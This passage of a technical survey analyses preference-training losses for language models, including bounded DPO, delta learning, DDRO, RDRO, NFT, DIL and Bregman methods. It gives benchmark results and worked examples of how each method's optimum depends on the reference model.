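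These guarantees cover one pair per prompt. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises. Bounded DPO also loses the link to density ratios. It scores a response differently depending on whether the response is chosen or rejected, so swapping the two responses no longer reverses the sign of the score difference, and the optimum is not a log-ratio of the two data distributions.

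On IFEval, the small Qwen model scored 27.2 with bounded DPO and 25.3 with DPO, and a seven-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 and 72.7. On school mathematics, the small model scored 30.0 and 27.5. Each figure comes from one run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance could explain gaps of this size. Adding an imitation term to DPO gave similar IFEval scores. With common settings, however, that term had at least ten times DPO's weight in the gradient on the chosen response, and the model drifted far from the reference.

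### Two weak models that improve a stronger one

The evidence so far is compatible with matching being desirable and departures from it doing limited harm. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counterexample. It paired responses from a small model with responses from an even smaller one, and used the pairs to improve a model that was either better than both or about as good as the larger one. The reference was a good model and resembled neither source.

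These experiments again started from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. The larger model's response was always the chosen one, with no check that it was better. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen model's own average | Rejected model's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
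| No preference training | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Mostly much stronger | Various | 63.0 |

The original data relied on models with up to 72 billion parameters and on about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Generating responses with the small Qwen models took about 6% of the computation. The recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

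Here, "weak" refers to a model's average score across tests. The 3B Qwen model still scored 63.1 on a test of competition mathematics, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so some of Tülu's improvement in mathematics may come from imitating it. Imitation cannot explain other gains, such as the rise in Tülu's score on school mathematics from 76.0 to 79.8 after training on pairs from the two smallest Qwen models, the better of which scored only 66.2.

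This is possible under the DPO formula. Suppose the reference gives the good, middling and bad answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chosen model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the rejected model gives them 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5. Both models are worse than the reference, but the chosen model is twice as likely as the rejected model to give the good answer. At a beta of one, the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04, which is better than all three models. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would lower the good answer's probability to 0.3. DPO would do the same if its reference matched the rejected model, because it would then recover the chosen distribution exactly.

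Geng and colleagues saw the same contrast in earlier experiments. They removed all responses from UltraFeedback that came from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO and fell to 56.1 with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In another experiment, they used the 8B model's own responses as the chosen ones and the 3B model's as the rejected ones, the arrangement for which Won and colleagues derived the ideal rejected distribution. The 8B model gained 0.4 points with these labels and lost 0.7 with the labels swapped.

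The learned ratio can also extrapolate badly beyond the training data. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81 and turned nearly every word into a heading. After supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses, it wrote 4.4 per response. No training response had more than three headings, so the data did not determine what should happen beyond three, and the network extended the trend.

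### How large the difference has to be

To find out which pairs work, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose as the difference between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they were as good as those of the model in training, but further improvement added little. Pairs with chosen responses from the 3B model gave larger gains than supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model.

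Pan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about chosen responses from the same starting checkpoint. One possible reason is that all their pairs differed enough to fall on the flat part of the curve, where changing the rejected responses would do little. This is a guess, because the two rating scales are not comparable. The labels also differ, since a reward model picked the winner in Pan and colleagues' data, while the label in Geng and colleagues' data records the source, so the optimum does depend on the rejected distribution there. However, the size heuristic matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, close to the heuristic's 63.4.

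Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from a 72B model, and the rejected ones came from a 32B model in one and a 14B model in the other. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both are much better than what the model can write. They do not explain what makes a difference between responses informative, apart from its size.

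### Why errors can cancel

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for linear classifiers. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker one. On average, each training step moves the student's weights in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the better and the worse teacher. The better teacher's weights are more closely aligned with the correct ones, so the difference has a component in the correct direction even if both teachers are poor. It also contains their errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost at right angles to the student's own, so at first they do little harm. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

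The theorem guarantees improvement, but the improvement can be tiny. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the student in this example can reach at most 80.2%, and training indefinitely would lower it to 57%. If the teachers instead err in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction, and training indefinitely would bring the student to about 85%. Two models from one family probably share many errors, which may be why such pairs work so well, although language models are very different from the linear classifiers in this example.

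This proof does not use the reference, and its loss is a simplified one related to SimPO's. Geng and colleagues found that their pairs also improve language models trained with SimPO itself.

The Qwen pairs behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 are also of this kind, but the two models differ much more in size than in Geng and colleagues' recipe, and the model that writes the chosen responses is not weak. These releases are therefore better evidence for labelling by source than for using weak responses.

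## Training losses that estimate the preferred-to-rejected ratio directly

DPO learns the ratio of preferred to rejected probabilities and multiplies the reference by it, so any difference between the reference and the rejected distribution carries over to the policy. Several newer losses are derived from density-ratio estimation instead of the Bradley-Terry model. Turning the ratio into a policy still requires an assumption about the reference, and some of these losses use a different one from DPO.

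### Direct density ratio optimisation

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, object to the Bradley-Terry model because it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Their method, DDRO, trains on single responses labelled good or bad instead of comparisons, and is designed to reproduce the distribution of preferred responses.

DDRO rests on the mixture assumption, which is that the reference is a weighted average of the preferred and rejected distributions:

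$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=\alpha\,\pi_w(y)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_l(y),\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

In this setup, the reference model generates the responses, and annotators label a share $\alpha$ of them good. Higuchi and Suzuki assume $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt.

If the assumption holds, the reference and the preferred distribution together determine the rejected one. Putting the policy in place of the preferred distribution gives an implied rejected distribution,

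$$\tilde\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y)}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the earlier three-answer example, the preferred probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected ones are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At $\alpha=0.5$, the reference must be 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. With this reference, a policy implies the correct rejected distribution if and only if it equals the preferred distribution.

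Training compares the model's ratio $g_\theta=\tilde\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$ with the true ratio $g^*=\pi_l/\pi_w$. The measure of error is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function $f$ and its tangent line:

$$B_f(g^*\,\|\,g_\theta)=f(g^*)-f(g_\theta)-f'(g_\theta)\,(g^*-g_\theta).$$

Nobody knows $g^*$, but the loss averages this gap over chosen responses, and there the only term that mixes $g^*$ with the policy is $f'(g_\theta)\,\pi_l/\pi_w$. Its average over chosen responses equals the average of $f'(g_\theta)$ over rejected ones, so samples from the two distributions are enough. With $f(t)=t\log t-(1+t)\log(1+t)$ the loss becomes, up to a constant,

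$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\log\bigl(1+g_\theta(y)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_l}\log\bigl(1+1/g_\theta(y)\bigr).$$

This is the ordinary two-sample classifier loss, with the policy as $p$ and the implied rejected distribution as $q$. The denominator changes with the policy, whereas in DPO it is fixed.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

The divergence is zero only when the policy equals the preferred distribution. Higuchi and Suzuki also bound the error with limited data. The expected squared difference between the policy's probabilities and the preferred ones, averaged over preferred responses, is at most

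$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 m^2\mu}\Bigl[4L\,(\mathcal{R}_{n^+}+\mathcal{R}_{n^-})+\text{lowest divergence the model can reach}\Bigr].$$

$\mathcal{R}$ measures how flexible the model is and usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of responses. $L$ and $\mu$ limit how steep and how flat, respectively, certain functions of the ratio can be. $m$ is the smallest probability of any response that the preferred distribution can produce.

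The theorem requires $g_\theta$ to stay in a bounded interval for every policy the model can represent. With the logistic loss, the interval must also be bounded away from zero. This excludes the case where some preferred response never appears among the rejected ones, since the true ratio is then zero. The bound also contains $1/m^2$, and $m$ is tiny for text. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. The policy still converges in the limit, but the bound is far too loose to predict anything about a real dataset.

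Consistency is also less of an advantage than it sounds, because supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses converges to the preferred distribution too, without any assumption about the reference. DDRO adds a use for the rejected responses, but they carry information about the preferred distribution only through the mixture assumption. If that assumption is false, training on them pulls the policy towards a wrong target.

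### Gradient spikes and the smoothing that removes them

In preliminary runs, Higuchi and Suzuki found sudden spikes in the gradient, which the loss formula may explain. On a rejected response, the loss goes to infinity as the policy's probability approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\alpha$, where the implied rejected probability reaches zero. Beyond that point the logarithm is undefined. At $\alpha=0.5$, a rejected response reaches the limit when the policy gives it twice its reference probability. That is an increase of only 0.69 nats, or 0.0035 nats per token over 200 tokens, and a single update on other responses could easily cause it.

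Passing each response's loss through $\log\sigma$ before averaging suppresses the spikes by stopping any one response from dominating the average. Two other smoothing functions also suppressed them. But the smoothed loss has a different minimum, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

We can work out how different. Write $\rho=\pi_l/\pi_w$ for the true ratio at an output. Without smoothing the best $g$ is $\rho$. With smoothing it is

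$$g=\frac{2\rho-1}{2-\rho}\qquad\text{for }\tfrac12<\rho<2.$$

Outside that range the minimum lies at an extreme. Training pushes an output's probability towards the ceiling of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\alpha$ if the output is more than twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and towards zero if it is more than twice as common among the rejected ones. In the three-answer example, with the mixture assumption exactly true, the smoothed loss gives the answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0, whereas the original loss would give 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Many developers might like the smoothed policy better, but it differs from the preferred distribution.

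DDRO's stated objective also includes a KL penalty, but Higuchi and Suzuki left it out of the gradient for stability, so it had no effect on training.

The table compares DDRO with DPO and with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method for single labelled responses whose loss is based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The first two columns of scores come from a dataset of single responses and the last two from a dataset of pairs, which DDRO used without the pairing.

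| Model | KTO, single responses | DDRO, single responses | DPO, pairs | DDRO, pairs split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 73.6 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.1 | 57.4 | 58.9 | 67.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73.4 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 66.4 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 59.7 |

KTO beat DDRO by 14 to 15 points on this test, although Higuchi and Suzuki write that it "slightly outperforms" DDRO. DDRO did better than KTO on TruthfulQA with all four models, and it beat DPO by 4 to 8 points on AlpacaEval. KTO ran at ten times DDRO's learning rate, so the gaps between them may reflect how far each policy moved as much as the loss. Both datasets derive from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, so the mixture assumption was false for both.

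### Relative density ratio optimisation

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, keep the mixture assumption but estimate a ratio that cannot blow up. The ratio of rejected to preferred is unbounded when the two distributions barely overlap. The ratio of the preferred distribution to a mixture that contains it is not:

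$$r^*(y)=\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\alpha\,\pi_w(y)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_l(y)}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

Under the mixture assumption the denominator is the reference, so the policy's ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ should equal $r^*$. The method, RDRO, is NCE with the reference as the noise distribution, except that it has no noise samples. It substitutes the labelled data, counting chosen responses with weight $\alpha$ and rejected ones with weight $1-\alpha$. With $T=\log[\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, the loss is

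$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^T)-T\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_l}\bigl[(1-\alpha)\log(1+e^T)\bigr].$$

The gradient on each response is a coefficient times the gradient of its log-probability. The coefficient for a chosen response is $(1+\alpha)\sigma(T)-1$, which lies between $-1$ and $\alpha$. For a rejected response, it is $(1-\alpha)\sigma(T)$, which lies between 0 and $1-\alpha$. Takahashi and colleagues point out that bounding each response's coefficient differs from gradient clipping, which shrinks the total gradient only after a few extreme responses may have set its direction. They still clipped gradients because the gradient of a log-probability can be large.

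The coefficient on a chosen response reaches zero when its probability is $1/\alpha$ times the reference's, and changes sign beyond that. So $\alpha$ also limits how much the policy can raise a chosen response's probability. At $\alpha=0.5$, a chosen response can gain only 0.69 nats in total, whatever its length, whereas under DPO with a beta of 0.1, a response that wins 75% of comparisons should gain 11 nats over its rival. RDRO doesn't limit how far a rejected response can fall, although the downward push weakens as it falls.

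The error bound's leading coefficient is $2/(\alpha\mu)$, which doesn't depend on $m$ and is 500,000 times smaller than DDRO's at $\alpha=0.5$ and $m=0.001$. But the bound is still on squared differences between whole-response probabilities, and for long responses those are negligible even when the policy is badly wrong. The proof also needs upper and lower limits on the curvature of $f$. With the logistic $f$, such limits exist only if the policy's ratio to the reference stays bounded and away from zero, and the loss doesn't keep that ratio away from zero for rejected responses.

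### RDRO on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3

Takahashi and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on two datasets for one pass each, and set $\alpha$ to the share of chosen responses in the data. The first dataset has one labelled response per prompt, with 6,088 chosen and 9,644 rejected, so $\alpha=0.39$. The second splits 6,750 pairs into single responses, so $\alpha=0.5$. For DPO and SimPO, they kept the same pairs intact. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three seeds.

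| Data and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt: KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| One response per prompt: DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| One response per prompt: RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs: KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Split pairs: DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs: RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
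| Pairs: DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Pairs: SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

RDRO had a statistically significant advantage over DDRO on the two Llama models with the first dataset, but no advantage with the second. DPO was clearly better on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama 8B scored 70.1% after RDRO, 61.5% after DDRO and 19.0% after KTO with the first dataset, which suggests that DDRO and KTO had damaged the model. The training curves are consistent with this, since DDRO moved the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses much further from zero than RDRO did. RDRO had larger gradients, so DDRO's smoothing had reduced the gradients without keeping the policy near the reference.

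Takahashi and colleagues name two limitations of RDRO. It needs a label on every response, and it uses one $\alpha$ for all prompts although the share of good responses surely varies between them. They note that both datasets may violate the second condition, but say that RDRO performed well anyway and that changing $\alpha$ made little difference. On the first dataset, RDRO beat DDRO at every value they tried. This is reassuring about tuning, but it also suggests that RDRO's performance doesn't depend on the mixture assumption being true, in which case the theory doesn't explain that performance.

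### What RDRO learns when the mixture assumption fails

The last form of the loss needs no assumption to be well defined, so we can minimise it for any reference. At a single output, the derivative with respect to $T$ is zero when

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\alpha\pi_w(y)+(1-\alpha)\pi_l(y)}=\pi_w(y)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\alpha\pi_w(y)+(1-\alpha)\pi_l(y)}.$$

An error factor again multiplies the preferred distribution. In DPO at $\beta=1$, the factor is the reference divided by the rejected distribution, and here it is the reference divided by the mixture. DDRO without smoothing has the same minimum at each output, because its best $g$ is $\pi_l/\pi_w$ for any reference.

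These values need not sum to one. DPO can rescale them without changing its loss, but RDRO, like NCA, fixes the level of each ratio, so when the values don't sum to one, even its best policy can't match them all. The table shows the results at $\alpha=0.5$ for the three-answer example and the references used earlier.

| Reference | Minimum at each output | Sum | Best policy over the three answers |
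|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 |
| Same as preferred | 1.03, 0.30, 0.03 | 1.36 | 0.72, 0.25, 0.03 |
| Same as rejected | 0.17, 0.30, 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.20, 0.52, 0.28 |
| Mostly bad (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) | 0.02, 0.09, 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.88 |

A reference equal to the rejected distribution is ideal for DPO at $\beta=1$ but a poor choice for RDRO. The ceiling of $1/\alpha$ explains the last two rows, because RDRO can at most double the probability of the good answer. If that answer is rare under the reference, it stays rare under the policy, whereas DPO raised its probability twentyfold from the mostly bad reference. RDRO does better than DPO when the reference is too good. From the preferred distribution, it gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.25 and 0.03, compared with DPO's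 0.92, 0.08 and 0.004.

When the sum is below one and there are responses outside the data, the policy can do better than the last column. It can reach the minimum at all three answers and give the remaining probability to unseen text without raising the loss. With the mostly bad reference, unseen text would get 64% of the total probability.

### When the assumption holds by construction

If the reference writes every response and an annotator labels each one, pooling the good and bad responses gives back the reference. The mixture assumption then holds exactly, with $\alpha$ equal to the share of responses labelled good for that prompt, and the only possible error is in $\alpha$. On a hard prompt where 10% of responses are good, the reference in the example would give the three answers probabilities of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55. If $\alpha$ is set to 0.5 for all prompts, the policy that minimizes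 RDRO's loss gives the good answer a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.60.

The original DPO recipe fits the assumption even better. It draws two responses from the reference and labels one the winner. A randomly picked member of the pair is a draw from the reference, so the winners' and losers' distributions average to the reference with $\alpha=0.5$ on every prompt, regardless of the prompt's difficulty or how the annotator chooses. In the earlier example with a uniform reference, the winners had frequencies of 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15, and the losers had the same frequencies in reverse order. RDRO would recover the winners' distribution exactly.

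The preferred distribution is only what a developer gets by sampling two responses and keeping the better one. DPO at $\beta=1$, trained on the same comparisons, gives the good answer a probability of 0.84. A method that reproduces the preferred distribution can't do better than the chosen responses in one round, so it has to repeat the process with fresh samples to improve further.

### Negative-aware fine-tuning

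In mathematics, a program can check each answer, which makes repeated sampling and labelling cheap. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use this setting for negative-aware fine-tuning. In each round the current model writes several answers to every question, and the checker marks them right or wrong. With $r_q$ for the share of right answers to question $q$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y)=r_q\,\pi^+(y)+(1-r_q)\,\pi^-(y),$$

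where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's own distributions over right and wrong answers. This is the mixture assumption with a separate $\alpha$ for each question, estimated from the answers themselves. The old model is the reference, and the next round replaces it.

The policy learns $\pi^+$ from right answers by ordinary supervised training. It learns from wrong answers by raising their likelihood under the implied negative policy, $(\pi_{\text{old}}-r_q\pi_\theta)/(1-r_q)$. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training on wrong answers alone recovers $\pi^+$. For questions with a success rate of one half, the loss equals DDRO's loss before smoothing, up to scale and a constant.

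The practical version departs from the theorem in two ways. It applies the formula to each token's probability with the same $r_q$, because whole-response ratios vary too much. The identity holds for single tokens only if each token's weight is the chance that an answer starting with the tokens before it turns out correct, and that chance changes along the answer. The practical version also caps the penalty on wrong answers. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues loosened the cap to bring the loss closer to the exact formula, so NFT, like DDRO, works better with a loss that no longer has the guarantee.

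The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Rejection fine-tuning is the same procedure without the wrong answers, and DAPO is a strong reinforcement learning method.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Repeated DPO | 48.9 | – |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Training on right answers alone produced about four fifths of the gain on the larger model, and adding wrong answers produced the rest. Rejection fine-tuning and NFT have the same ideal target in each round, so the difference in their results must come from limited data and short training. Rejection fine-tuning also made the model's answers less varied over time, while NFT made them more varied, and this added variety may have helped later rounds find new solutions.

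This is the best evidence that a ratio-based loss works well when its assumption about the reference is true. It doesn't show how much the assumption matters, because nobody ran NFT on answers from a different model. Chen and colleagues also show that, with suitable weights on the questions, NFT's first update after sampling is identical to that of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. So NFT may work well more because of fresh samples and a reliable checker than because of the ratio.

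### Direct imitation learning

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* proposes a family of losses called direct imitation learning (DIL). These losses estimate the ratio of the preferred distribution to the reference distribution, which requires samples from both. The dataset has no samples from the reference, so DIL substitutes the rejected responses. The paper acknowledges that chosen responses could also be mixed in, but it uses only rejected ones because it aims to make them less likely and reports that this choice works well in practice.

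With the squared-error version, the loss on a pair is

$$-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2.$$

At each output, the loss is minimized when $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_w/\pi_l$, and the other versions of DIL have the same minimizer. The policy is therefore the preferred distribution $\pi_w$ times DPO's mismatch factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_l$, as in DPO at $\beta=1$. The logistic version is RDRO's loss with $\alpha=0$. The self-play method SPACE also uses this loss, but it draws its rejected responses from the reference, so $\pi_l=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the substitution is correct.

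Like NCA, DIL fixes the level of each ratio. During training on UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell less under DIL than under DPO or SimPO. Llama 3 8B scored 46.3% on school mathematics problems before preference training, 49.0% after DIL, 38.7% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO. Mistral 7B scored 32.2% after DIL and 21.8% after DPO, but 36.6% after KTO. With Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred DIL's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 65% of the time, and DPO's 59% of the time. NCA showed a similar pattern on reasoning tasks, so fixing the level is a likelier cause of these results than a better-matched reference.

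All these methods treat a response as good if its ratio of preferred to rejected is high. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) shows when this ratio follows the true ranking in a dataset that ranks several responses to each prompt. It does so if, for any two ranks, the higher one contributes relatively more to the preferred data than to the rejected data. A dataset builder who controls these contributions can check the condition. However, the condition applies only to the ratio, so the reference can still reverse the order in the policy.

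### Bregman preference optimisation

Kim and colleagues change DPO's loss but deliberately keep its target. Let $z$ be the difference between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $R=e^{-z}$. DPO's loss, $\log(1+R)$, reaches its minimum when $R$ equals the odds of the reverse label. They prove that every Bregman divergence between $R$ and those odds reaches its minimum at the same point, and they call the resulting family of losses Bregman preference optimisation (BPO). Because the reference is part of $R$, every loss in the family has the same optimum as DPO and the same mismatch.

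The losses differ in how they weight each pair. DPO uses a weight of $R/(1+R)$. The paper's preferred version, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), uses $(R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda})/4$, with an adjustable $\lambda$. Both weights are one half at the start of training. At $\lambda=0.5$, a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of $z=4$ has a weight of 1.85 in SBA, compared with 0.018 in DPO. A pair ranked wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 101 in SBA, compared with 0.98 in DPO.

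With one vote per pair, as in UltraFeedback, nothing offsets the growing weight, and the loss on the pair falls without limit. SBA then keeps widening gaps that DPO would leave unchanged, and Kim and colleagues did observe a wider spread of implied rewards.

| Setting | DPO | BPO with SBA |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B, win rate against chosen responses | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| Dialogue, entropy of responses | 2.80 | 3.01 |
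| Summaries, GPT-J, win rate against chosen responses | 47.0 | 61.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B, length-controlled | 15.1 | 19.1 |

The other divergences gained less, with dialogue win rates from 48.5 to 51.0. The paper's headline score of 55.9 on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B comes from applying SBA to SimPO, which has no reference model. SimPO alone scored 53.7. In the dialogue and summary tests, Kim and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ but used the same beta and learning rate for all losses. DPO often improves with a smaller beta, so tuning beta alone might produce some of SBA's gain. SBA's higher entropy is evidence against this, because a smaller beta usually makes responses less varied.

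### Bregman safety optimisation

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, extend the same family to data with two labels, one for which response is more helpful and one for whether each response is safe. They subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. For two responses $a$ and $b$, with $s=1$ if a response is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{P(a\succ b)}{P(b\succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta}e^{-C(s_a-s_b)/\beta}.$$

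The first two factors come from DPO. The third is new and can offset a reference that favours unsafe responses, but only by a fixed amount and only between safe and unsafe responses. With the logistic loss, the method reduces to SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety margin had no derivation.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a very large $C$ made training unstable, so they edited the data first. They swapped the labels when the more helpful response was unsafe and the other was safe, and dropped the pair when both were unsafe. After this edit the safe response is preferred in every mixed pair, so the optimal gap is infinite for any $C$ and the formula above no longer describes the optimum. $C$ affects only the weights. Their best settings were $C=30$ and $\lambda=0.2$ with the SBA loss. By the published formula, a mixed pair then starts with a weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with one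 half for a pair of two safe responses. Gradient clipping presumably kept these weights from ruining the model, but any batch with a mixed pair would have trained it almost entirely on safety.

On a test set of about 3,000 prompts, BSO had the highest helpfulness score and the highest share of harmless responses with both Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, ahead of SafeDPO and two multi-stage methods. It was sensitive to its settings, and on the Qwen model harmlessness dropped when $C$ reached 40 and both measures collapsed once $\lambda$ reached 0.6. Every run used the starting public checkpoint as the reference, so these results show the value of the safety labels and the weighting but not the effect of the reference.
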